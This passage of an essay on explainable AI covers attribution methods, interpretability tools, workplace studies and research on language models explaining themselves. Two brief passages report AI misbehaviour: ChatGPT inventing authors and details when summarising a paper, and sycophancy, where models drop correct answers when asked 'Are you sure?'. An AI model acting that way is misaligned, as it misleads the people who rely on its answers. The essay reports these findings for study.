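Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the whole difference and whose attributions for a sum of two models are the sum of the separate attributions. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about the model's behaviour. In the loan example, the contributions depend only on the four scores in the table, which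 don't determine whether paying off a thousand of debt would raise her score, lower it or do nothing. If she wants to know that, the bank should run the network again with a thousand less debt. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding what you want to know and then querying the model repeatedly.

The treatment of unknown inputs also causes trouble. Strictly, SHAP averages the score over the values that a missing input might take, given the known inputs. Many programs instead treat the inputs as independent, so they may test the network on combinations that hardly exist, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage. But under the strict definition, an input that the network ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the network uses. The same problem arose with race in the COMPAS dispute. Exact calculation also soon becomes impractical as the number of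 inputs grows. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the contributions from a sample.

### When the methods disagree

LIME, one of SHAP's best-known rivals, uses the local simple models that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

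The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty inputs each, than on one of criminal defendants, with seven each, perhaps because twenty inputs can be ranked in many more ways. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches of the image in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

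Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how steeply the score changes around the applicant, while SHAP measures how far each input moved her score from the average. If her debt were exactly average, the calculation above would give it a contribution of zero, yet LIME might find that every extra thousand of debt would lower her score sharply, and both would be right. Nearly all the data scientists knew that the raw numbers weren't comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most.

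The harder problem is deciding what to do when the methods disagree. When the researchers surveyed people who work with these tools about how they resolve disagreements, 86% of the responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or to not knowing. This undermines the claim that outside explanations are independent. The bank doesn't have to rely on the network's own account of its decision, but the applicant has to rely on the bank, which could run six methods and send her whichever explanation it liked best.

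Testing the explanations would be a better way to choose. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that a good description of how a model uses its inputs should let you predict what the model will do. They turn each explanation into a set of curves, one per input. For a new case, they add up the readings from the curves and compare the total with the model's output. They don't tune anything along the way, so a good result can't come from clever fitting.

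Selbæk and Hammer tried their new test on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones, and no explanation method scored best on all of them. When the inputs were independent, SHAP came slightly behind partial dependence plots, an older technique that shows the average prediction at each value of one input. On real data with correlated inputs, SHAP did best. They also deliberately damaged some explanations to see whether the usual quality measures would detect it. One measure failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and others, which reward an explanation for concentrating on a few inputs, scored the damaged version higher than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer admit that their test is narrow, since it measures how much information an explanation contains and not whether a person could understand it. Still, the bank's auditor could run it without trusting the network or the bank.

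### Taking the network apart

All of these attribution methods explain a score in terms of the inputs but don't describe the computation in between. Mechanistic interpretability studies that computation, mostly in language models, for which readable substitutes are also hardest to find.

Single units are a bad place to start because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept becomes a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap. Researchers try to separate the patterns with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that takes the list of numbers from one layer, x, converts it into a much longer list, f, and then rebuilds the original from f. Training minimises

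‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises poor rebuilding. The second penalises every entry in the long list that isn't zero, so for any given text almost all of them end up at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by collecting the texts that activate it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) split a layer of 512 units in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers forced it far above its normal level, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is better evidence than any collection of texts that activate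 the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. The catalogue was incomplete, though. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Finding a feature doesn't prove that the network used it for a particular answer. To find out, researchers use activation patching, which on the bank's network would go like this:

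1. Run the network on the average applicant, who scores 0.60, and store the output of every unit.
2. Run it on the refused applicant, who scores 0.42.
3. Run her application again, but partway through replace the output of one unit with the stored value from the average applicant. Let the rest of the calculation continue as normal.
4. Record the new score, put the unit back and repeat with the next one.

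Suppose replacing one unit raises her score to 0.54. That closes 0.12 of the 0.18 gap, so the unit accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two applicants' scores. Researchers can do the same with a feature or a whole layer, and the experiment that changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento was an intervention of this kind.

Patching, like changing the inputs, can miss a cause when another cause would produce the same result without it. It also mixes values from two applicants, which can put the network in a state that no real application would produce.

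By 2025 researchers could combine these tools to trace some answers from start to finish. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues drew diagrams of which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence which others, then checked the diagrams by intervening on the model. They got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only part of the mechanism. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

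Two other results from 2025 were more discouraging. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in users' messages. A simple classifier trained directly on the network's activations did better, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Two careful teams could therefore produce rather different lists of what is in the same network, which is a problem for the argument that outside explanation is valuable because others can repeat it. A patching experiment is easier to repeat, since anyone with the model and the stored values can make the same replacement and see whether the output changes.

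Getting access to the model is often difficult. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) point out in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that the best-known language models run on company servers, where outsiders can't inspect the weights. They also doubt that opening up a model would help most people. They describe a schoolboy who wants to use ChatGPT for his homework, and ask what good it would do him to know what activates neuron 2142.

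A researcher's explanation of a model would do an ordinary user very little good directly, but the user can still benefit from it, just as passengers benefit from aircraft inspections without reading the reports. Passengers do need an inspector who isn't working only for the airline. Most people with full access to a commercial language model work for the company that built it, so the independent check is often weaker in practice than in principle.

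### Descriptions written by a second machine

There are also far too many features for people to read. At one minute per feature, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to get through 34 million. Researchers therefore use language models for much of the describing.

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what individual units in GPT-2, a much older model, respond to. They showed GPT-4 some texts, along with how strongly a unit had responded to each word, and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description, had it predict the unit's responses to other text, and scored the description by how closely the predictions followed the real responses. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 units, about a third of one per cent, got a description that scored at least 0.8. Researchers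 now use much the same method to label features from sparse autoencoders, which are generally easier to describe than single units.

GPT-4, the explainer here, is itself an opaque model, but nobody has to take its description of a unit on trust, because they can compare the predictions made from it with the unit's recorded responses. However, a description can evidently predict when a feature responds without revealing anything the network has learned to do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to networks whose weights were random and so had learned nothing. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained networks.

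People still have to decide which features to investigate, whether to trust the scoring and which interventions would prove a description wrong. Some researchers go further and train a model to describe its own features. This saves more labour, but the explainer is then no longer separate from the machine.

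## How people explain AI systems to each other at work

Most people who use an AI system at work can't patch its units or compare attribution methods, so they often ask a colleague what an output means. The colleague may know little more about the system than they do. Researchers who observed this over months or years inside organisations found that the colleague's explanation can change the decision as well as describe it.

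Hafermalz and Huysman (2021), in *Please Explain*, complained that the debate about explainable AI (XAI) had largely ignored organisations. They examined the ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group and the plans for an XAI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They asked who in an organisation would use an explanation, for what purpose, and where it would reside. An explanation might refer to rules fixed in advance, give a step-by-step account of what happened, or reconstruct events afterwards. The guidelines also call for explanations of how far an AI system influences an organisation's decisions. Hafermalz and Huysman thought these would be enormously complicated to provide, and a study of the Dutch police supports their view.

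### The crime map

The Dutch police built a system to predict where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes would occur. It coloured squares on a map, darker for higher probabilities, but gave no reasons. Intelligence officers, back-office staff who until then had mostly searched databases for their colleagues, had to explain the map. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports on a study of a group of these officers from October 2016 to April 2019. One of the researchers spent 565 hours observing their work at a station in a large city and held 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers.

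At first the intelligence officers just copied the map's predictions into a Word document. For each weekly overview, they selected a timeframe from a menu 168 times and typed in every prediction. The police managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then tried to find out why squares turned red. One of them, whom the researchers call Fred, explained that the right response depended on the cause. If a square was red because of past burglaries, more patrols might prevent the next one. If it was red because the residents had money, the police should warn them to improve their locks. But the data scientists worked in another building and met the officers only about twice a year. They sent a list of the model's variables and said the model could not easily show why it had made a particular prediction.

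So the officers looked for reasons in the police records, sometimes with good results. They noticed that the system often predicted burglaries in the morning, and that people who had been out all day reported a burglary as happening between, for example, 8:00 and 18:00. They reasoned that the data scientists must have counted only the start of that period. When the officers suggested a better method, the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one.

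The officers also learned that the managers wanted as little text as possible. They cut the list from an average of 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two. They added details that the police could act on, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts.

Some of these changes altered the content of the predictions. The officers deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before, which were the predictions that added most to the recent crime reports. They also added potential suspects, sometimes with a name and a photograph. The data scientists had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, so the officers' explanations undid that safeguard.

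Eventually the officers more or less stopped explaining the map. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for sorting past crime reports, drew their own conclusions from it, and at most checked those conclusions against the map. The managers got a single slide with a short recommendation, which they usually followed without knowing that the officers had replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgement. The head of the intelligence department wanted to keep it that way, because he thought managers needed a clear recommendation and shouldn't be bothered with the tools behind it.

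While the officers were still editing the predictions, the station won a national award for a 47% fall in burglaries in one year. The managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg and her colleagues point out that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime, and the officers were throwing away most of the predictions anyway. The study can't show whether the officers' advice was better or worse than the map.

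### An explanation the officers could have had

Waardenburg and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the officers and the algorithm was impassable. That seems too strong for this system, which was a logistic regression and not a deep neural network. A logistic regression calculates the probability p of a crime in a square from

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇.

Each x is one of 47 facts about the square, such as the average house price or the number of burglaries in the last two weeks. Each b is a weight that the model learned from three years of records. Because the model adds the terms together, anyone with the weights could compare a red square with an average one and see which terms account for the difference.

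Nineteen of the terms describe the population and 28 describe past crime, so adding up each group separately would have largely answered Fred's question. Another officer said that even the top three variables for each prediction would help. That list would be a little riskier than the two sums, because training can divide the weight fairly arbitrarily between variables that rise and fall together.

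Much of the opacity therefore came from the organisation. The data scientists assumed that intelligence officers didn't need to understand the model because, as one put it, "they just get the maps". Waardenburg and her colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm was relatively simple and that the separation between departments hindered contact. Such separation isn't inevitable. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes how the developers of a hiring system alternated between excluding and including hiring experts' knowledge. It concludes that machine learning and expertise depend on each other.

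### Radiologists and unexplained circles

Radiologists study the images and form a view before they see an AI tool's results, whereas the intelligence officers began with no view about where the next burglary would be. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

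All three departments used tools based on neural networks that had good published test results but did not explain their outputs. Radiologists in all three disagreed with their tool in most of the cases the researchers observed, and the disagreement made them less certain. But only the lung specialists regularly took the tool's results into account.

A lung radiologist looks through the many thin slices of a CT scan for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer. An AI tool circled suspicious spots. When it circled one that the radiologist had passed over, she zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI. In one case the tool circled three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. After checking them, he added two to his diagnosis and rejected the third.

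The breast specialists saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the marks their AI tool made on a mammogram and dismissed them. The specialists who assess the age of children's bones had only one X-ray of a hand to go on, and their tool's estimate was already filled in on the report form. Neither group did the checks that the lung specialists did. Lebovitz and colleagues report that these specialists either ignored the AI results or accepted them without much reflection.

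The difference probably has a lot to do with how easily radiologists could check the tool's findings. Lung specialists worried about missing nodules, and when the tool circled a possible one, they had plenty of images in which to look again. Breast specialists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it. A mark on the image didn't help them much with that decision, and after years of checking marks that turned out to be false alarms, they had concluded that checking them wasn't worth the time.

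The lung specialists never found out why the tool circled a spot, though. One of them suggested that it had mistaken bits of bone for nodules, which is plausible, but nobody tested it. They could do without a faithful explanation of the tool because they could examine the lung. Even so, the study doesn't show that their diagnoses were more accurate than the other groups'. For the mammograms, Lebovitz and colleagues say explicitly that without long-term data on patients' health they can't tell whether ignoring the tool did any harm. (Controlled experiments are better at measuring that.)

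### When the specialists don't know either

The police had data scientists who could have examined how the model worked, but in automated trading, even the specialists who build a system may be looking for an explanation. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) analyses one trading firm's efforts to explain the predictions of its deep neural network. Tung's industry summary of the paper, *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, describes it as a longitudinal, qualitative study of a high-frequency trading firm.

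Borch and Min found that explaining the network involved interaction that was both anthropomorphic and technomorphic. Anthropomorphism means treating a machine as if it were human, and technomorphism means roughly the reverse, understanding people in terms of machines. They liken the relationship to companionship between species. Someone who works with a dog for years can learn what it is likely to do without knowing anything about its brain, and a trader might get to know a network in a similar way. But this familiarity is based on past behaviour, so it may be a poor guide when the market does something new.

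*The Absorption and Multiplication of Uncertainty in Machine-learning-driven Finance* describes how firms that adopt machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets become uncertain about why the model predicts what it does. It calls this remaining problem "critical model uncertainty". The problem hasn't gone away. *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's announcement of Borch's new book, describes trading systems that are opaque even to their designers.

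Esposito quotes Borch and Min's view that research on explainability is too important to leave to computer scientists and engineers. The example of the trading firm partly supports this, since even technical experts had to work out how to relate to the machine. But it gives no reason to think that a sociologist would have understood the network any better.

### How an explanation turns into a decision

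In the case of the refused loan, the customer wants a reason, but the loan officer can't tell what produced the score. He looks through her file and picks out the car she bought on credit, because it fits what he knows about bad debts. He then writes her a letter giving the car as the reason. She can understand the letter and perhaps act on it, but he has no evidence that the car affected her score.

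So far only the explanation has changed, but the decision changes too if the loan officer begins to act on his own reasons. He might decide that the car is a one-off expense and approve the loan, or reject someone with a good score because something in the file bothers him. If his manager sees only a recommendation, she can't tell whether it came from the network, the officer or both.

This can be an improvement, because the person nearest to the case is often best placed to notice what the system misses. The network's only inputs are income and debt, while the loan officer may know that the applicant starts a better-paid job next week. The intelligence officers likewise noticed that the system was predicting car burglaries in places where cars weren't allowed, although a data scientist insisted that it was a parking area.

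It becomes a problem when the people who receive the advice don't know whose judgement they are following. The counterfactual test works on organisations as well as on models. If someone had secretly replaced the crime map with a random one in the early months, the managers would have received a different list. By the end, they would probably have received much the same slide, because the officers identified the problem first and looked at the map afterwards. Anyone who analysed the algorithm to explain the patrols would by then have been explaining the wrong thing. The managers could not have correctly answered the European guidelines' question about how far the system influenced their decisions, because they thought they were still using it.

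Explanations from colleagues may be easier to challenge when they are public. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (Kou and Gui, 2020) studied players of the online game *League of Legends*, whose automated moderation system penalises bad behaviour. Penalised players asked others on a forum what the penalty was for. The answers covered which behaviour the community considers unacceptable, how the system works and what to do next. The players had no more access to the system than the intelligence officers had, and a popular theory on a forum can easily be wrong. But other players could see the theory and object to it, whereas the police managers had no explanation in front of them to challenge.

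### Showing what colleagues did with the advice

Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed making this human part of the process visible, an approach they called social transparency. Alongside each recommendation, the system shows who received similar advice before, what they did with it, when, and why. This requires no access to the model, so it works equally well for a points table and a large neural network.

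Ehsan and Riedl illustrate social transparency with Aziz, a fictional software salesman from the study in which Ehsan and colleagues developed the idea. An AI system recommends a price to offer a client and lists the main factors behind it, such as sales targets, costs and what other clients paid. Aziz offers that price, and the client walks out. With social transparency, the screen would also have shown him that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the system's recommendation, and that one of them, a director, had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. The list of factors could have been faithful to the model and still left this out, because none of it was in the model.

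According to Ehsan and Riedl, the extra information helped people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge how far to trust the system, and gave them grounds for contesting its advice. That is encouraging, but the study used a fictional scenario, so it can't show that a firm would make better decisions with such a record. People might also copy each other. If the first two colleagues reject a sound price for bad reasons, the third may see their rejections and reject it too.

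The police would have benefited from a record like this. An intelligence officer might have written, for example, that they deleted a burglary prediction on Monday because the area had been quiet the previous week. A manager could then have asked whether that was a good reason. But officers would have had to fill in the record honestly, and they had found that managers preferred not to hear the details.

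Ehsan and Riedl think that explanation outside the model matters even more now that people use large language models. They asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. It made up the authors' names and the place of publication, and gave their framework three dimensions instead of two. One of them almost missed the extra dimension. He could correct it because he knew the paper.

Users could learn several things about an AI system without seeing inside the model. If a language model works with a search engine, users can inspect the documents it retrieved. They can also ask it a series of easier, related questions to see whether it knows the subject. Developers can tell users about mismatches between where a system was built and where it is used, for example if it learned from North American data but serves people in South Asia.

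This is sensible advice, but it doesn't replace examining the model. If doctors had recorded when they overruled the system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, the next doctor would have been warned, and might have learned that asthma patients need urgent care. But doctors can record only the mistakes they notice, so the record would not have shown which other groups of patients the model got wrong for the same reason.

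### What carries over to other workplaces

The police, hospital and trading studies each cover a single organisation, so they show how something happens better than how often it does. The Dutch police also had a strict hierarchy and managers who valued brevity. Waardenburg and colleagues expect that people in other occupations, such as radiology, might demand much more evidence, and the lung specialists did check more than the police managers. These studies are therefore not enough to conclude that intermediaries generally end up replacing the machine.

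All three studies also appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crime map coloured squares and the radiology tools drew marks or gave a number, so anyone who wanted a reason had to get it from a person. A language model gives a reason with its answer, in prose that an employee can forward unchanged. The employee might then add less of his own knowledge, or he might edit the text in ways that nobody else notices. Either way, the recipient would find it hard to tell which parts came from the model and which from the employee.

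## The case for training machines to explain themselves

Anyone can question a language model at any time in ordinary words. If the bank used one, the refused applicant could ask why it turned her down but lent to her brother, then ask whether selling the car would help. She wouldn't need access to the model's weights, a statistician or a helpful loan officer. Each extra question would cost the bank almost nothing.

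Supporters of self-explanation also argue that a model might be trained to describe itself better than any outsider could, an advantage researchers call privileged access. Outsiders have to reconstruct what the model did, whereas the model can run the same computation again when someone asks about it. Training would have to connect that computation to the words the model produces.

### Programs that recited their rules

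Some machines could explain themselves half a century ago. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules. A doctor who wondered why it wanted a particular test result could type "WHY", and it would print the rule it was working on. The explanation was faithful more or less automatically, because the program reached its conclusions with the same rules that it printed. (It could not explain why a rule made medical sense, since nobody had written that down.)

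A trained network has no such rule to print. A language model can't read its own weights, and most of its training is predicting text that people wrote. When asked for its reasons, it therefore tends to produce the kind of reasons people give. Ordinary training does little to reward it for giving its actual reasons, so several groups have tried to add that reward.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

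To train a model to describe itself accurately, researchers need questions about it to which they know the answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created some by giving models new preferences. They made up 100 characters who each faced one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat, while others chose between holidays or loans. The two options always differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character took whichever option had the higher total,

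w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where the a's are the option's values on the five attributes.

The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 50 choices by each character without ever showing it the weights. Afterwards they had it make new choices and used these to estimate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute.

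The weights that the fine-tuned GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, where 1 would be a perfect match. It couldn't have achieved this by guessing from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o's answers to the same questions had a correlation of only 0.10.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model to describe itself by fine-tuning it again on correct reports for half the characters. When they tested it on the other half, the correlation rose to 0.74. For reports about preferences the model already had, tested on 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result they know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

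A correlation of 0.74 means that the reported weights account for about 55% of the variation in the real ones. That is impressive for a model that never saw the weights it was reporting, but a bank that relied on such reports would sometimes tell applicants that debt mattered most when income did. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the model introspects. Fine-tuning it on the choices may also have taught it to describe them correctly. A model that learned to refuse people with high debts might also learn to say "high debt matters a lot", and nothing would guarantee that this description changed if the model's decisions did.

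### A contest between a model and an outsider

Accurate self-reports don't prove privileged access, because an outsider who had studied the same behaviour might do as well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore compared how well models predicted each other's replies. Each question described a prompt and asked about one property of the reply, such as its second letter or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

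After training on examples of its own behaviour, Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, trained on the same examples but predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama was likewise worse at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%) than GPT-4o was at predicting itself (49.4%). Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions after the first 10,000.

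The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from one of Anthropic's Claude models. Although they gave it no new practice in predicting itself, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%).

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, meaning that the network begins to work out its reply to the described prompt and then picks out the second letter, all before it produces a word. The network wouldn't have room to write a story internally before answering, which would explain why the models did no better than guesswork on longer replies, for instance when they had to name the main character of a story they would write.

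The contest gave a less encouraging result for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Language models often abandon a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", and people would want an explanation to reveal this kind of fault. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would do this, but GPT-4o predicted it for Llama with 76.5% accuracy, so self-knowledge gave no advantage.

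Binder and colleagues admit that their tasks have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know how a model would reply can run it. A model that can predict its answer also can't necessarily explain it, just as the loan officer may know that he'll refuse the next customer but be wrong about why.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) raise another objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data and may have different built-in tendencies, so each might predict itself better than the other model can simply because the two differ. A fairer test would use a second model that closely resembles the one it has to predict.

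### Training on measured answers

The experiments so far concern what a model would do or prefer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper first released in November 2025, go further and train models to describe their internal workings. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a model to explain, called the target, and leave it unchanged.
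2. Use outside methods to answer thousands of questions about the target.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the target to give those answers. This copy is the explainer.
4. Test the explainer on new questions, and compare it with other models that had the same training.

The training minimises

L = − average over q of log p(e | q), with e = T(M, q).

M is the target, q is a question about it, T is the outside method, and e is the answer that method gives. p(e | q) is the probability the explainer assigns to e. The penalty is about 0.1 if this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1, regardless of how reasonable the explainer's own answer sounds.

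Li and colleagues asked three types of question. The first is what a feature inside the target responds to, such as the names of cities. The second is whether activation patching would change the target's answer. For example, if part of the network's activity on a sentence about Paris were replaced with its activity on a sentence about Rome, would the answer change from France to Italy? The third is whether the answer would change if part of the input were missing. They added hints such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and trained the explainer to say how the target would answer without the hint.

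The third type puts the counterfactual test as a question. In the bank's case, the training data would pair questions like "If this applicant had an average debt, would the decision change?" with the result of running the model on that altered input.

After training, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 83.4% of the questions about hints in its own input completely correctly, up from 8.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same answers about Qwen, reached 58.1%. When the questions were about Llama instead, Llama did better than Qwen, but by a smaller margin, 63.8% to 56.7%.

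Qwen scored 64.0% when answering patching questions about itself, and Llama scored 54.1% when answering them about Qwen. But Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers withheld the activity they were patching in and trained it without that information. Qwen therefore achieved most of its success without reading that activity, perhaps by using the text of the question and information about how it usually responds.

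### Access or resemblance

From these results, Li and colleagues argue for the privileged access hypothesis, that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They examined this most closely with feature descriptions, where they tried several explainers on the same target, Llama-3.1-8B.

They tested each explainer in two ways. In the first test, another language model compared the explainer's descriptions of sparse autoencoder features with reference descriptions, and the table gives the average score out of 100. In the second, the explainers described whole activations (the full list of numbers at one point in the network), which they had never trained on. The second score measures how well a description predicts where the same pattern will appear in a text.

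| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a version tuned for chat) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned connection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random connection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The nearest-neighbours method involves no explainer at all. It finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description.

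The target's copy clearly beat Qwen and the much larger 70B model, but the target's close relatives did about as well. They scored slightly higher on features, but the differences are too small to be meaningful. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat version scored 57.1 and the target's own copy 43.5. They attribute this to the general skills that chat training gives a model. The result still contradicts their hypothesis as worded, unless a close relative counts as the same model.

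The explainer's similarity to the target explains these results better than whether the two are the same model. The researchers take a list of numbers from the target and insert it into the explainer's input, where a word would normally go, so the explainer doesn't look inside itself for the feature. A model that represents information in much the same way as the target can interpret those numbers more easily. The predecessor's activations were about 97% similar to the target's, and the chat version's about 85%.

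Results from the 70B model show how much the code matters. The model works with longer lists of numbers than the target does, so it needs an extra layer to translate the target's lists into its own format. The same explainer scored 63.9 on features when this layer started out random, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two models' activity on ordinary text.

The distinction hardly matters to a bank that only wants good descriptions, because it already has a copy of its own model. It matters more for the claim that a machine has a view of itself that nobody else can have. Li and colleagues may have found something more useful than privileged access, because if a closely related model can explain the original, so can a regulator's copy, and the regulator could train its own explainer without trusting the bank's.

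*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about success on such tests. It examined a popular test in which researchers tamper with a model's activity while it reads nine sentences, then ask it which sentence they altered. A fully pretrained model, OLMo 3 32B, answered correctly 89.6% of the time in the most favourable setting, but a very simple external classifier, given the model's activity, was correct 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier had already reached 98.3%, while the model's answers were no better than chance.

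The classifier had some advantage in this comparison, since it trained on 288 labelled examples and the model had none. Even so, the alteration leaves an easily found trace, which Rubin and colleagues could detect above chance even in networks with random weights. A model can therefore pass the test without any general ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues also cite work by Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports about an internal signal can depend on something that is only correlated with it. Training on interventions reduced the problem, which is a reason to prefer methods that change the model and record what happens over methods that only observe it.

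### When the training answers go out of date

Fine-tuning a model to explain itself also changes the model being explained. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the target model unchanged and training a copy to explain it, so strictly speaking the copy describes the original model rather than itself. A bank would presumably want one model that both makes decisions and explains them.

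Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when a model's behaviour changes while it is being trained to explain itself. Suppose Qwen originally answers A when a hint is present and B when it isn't. The training answer is then "Without the hint, the response would change to B." During training, however, the model starts answering B either way. The correct explanation is now that the response would stay the same, but the training data still contain the old one.

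The model usually described its current behaviour rather than repeating what it had learned. On test questions where the old and new explanations differed, its explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints in multiple-choice questions. The figure was 82% in a second task, where the model judged whether people posting on Reddit had behaved badly and had to say whether an added instruction changed the verdict. It was 63% in a third task, about whether a user's stated job affected the model's willingness to help. That is much closer to an even split, perhaps because the researchers had to infer refusals from free-form replies.

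The result depends on a second term in the training formula:

L = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀ ‖ p).

The first term rewards the training answers, as before. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the original model's probabilities for its ordinary answers, p₀, with the current model's, p, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a change in these probabilities.

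With the penalty weight λ set to 1, the model drifted only moderately, and its explanations described its current version better than its earlier one. Without the penalty, it drifted further, and its explanations fit the earlier version better. A surprisingly small penalty was enough to make them fit the current version better, with the effect appearing once λ reached about 0.005.

Guo and colleagues think the training answers have to stay roughly true of the model while it learns. They tested this by continually replacing the answers so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The advantage for current behaviour appeared when about 70% agreed and collapsed at 60%. But they also report evidence against their theory. Faster training made the model drift much further from the original answers, yet the advantage grew.

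The training answers didn't even have to come from the model being trained. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, and used the penalty to keep Qwen's behaviour from changing. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

This result partly addresses the objection about resemblance. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the drifted version. It matched that version's behaviour 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less than the drifted version did when explaining itself. Both copies had started from identical weights, so differences in their original training can't explain the gap.

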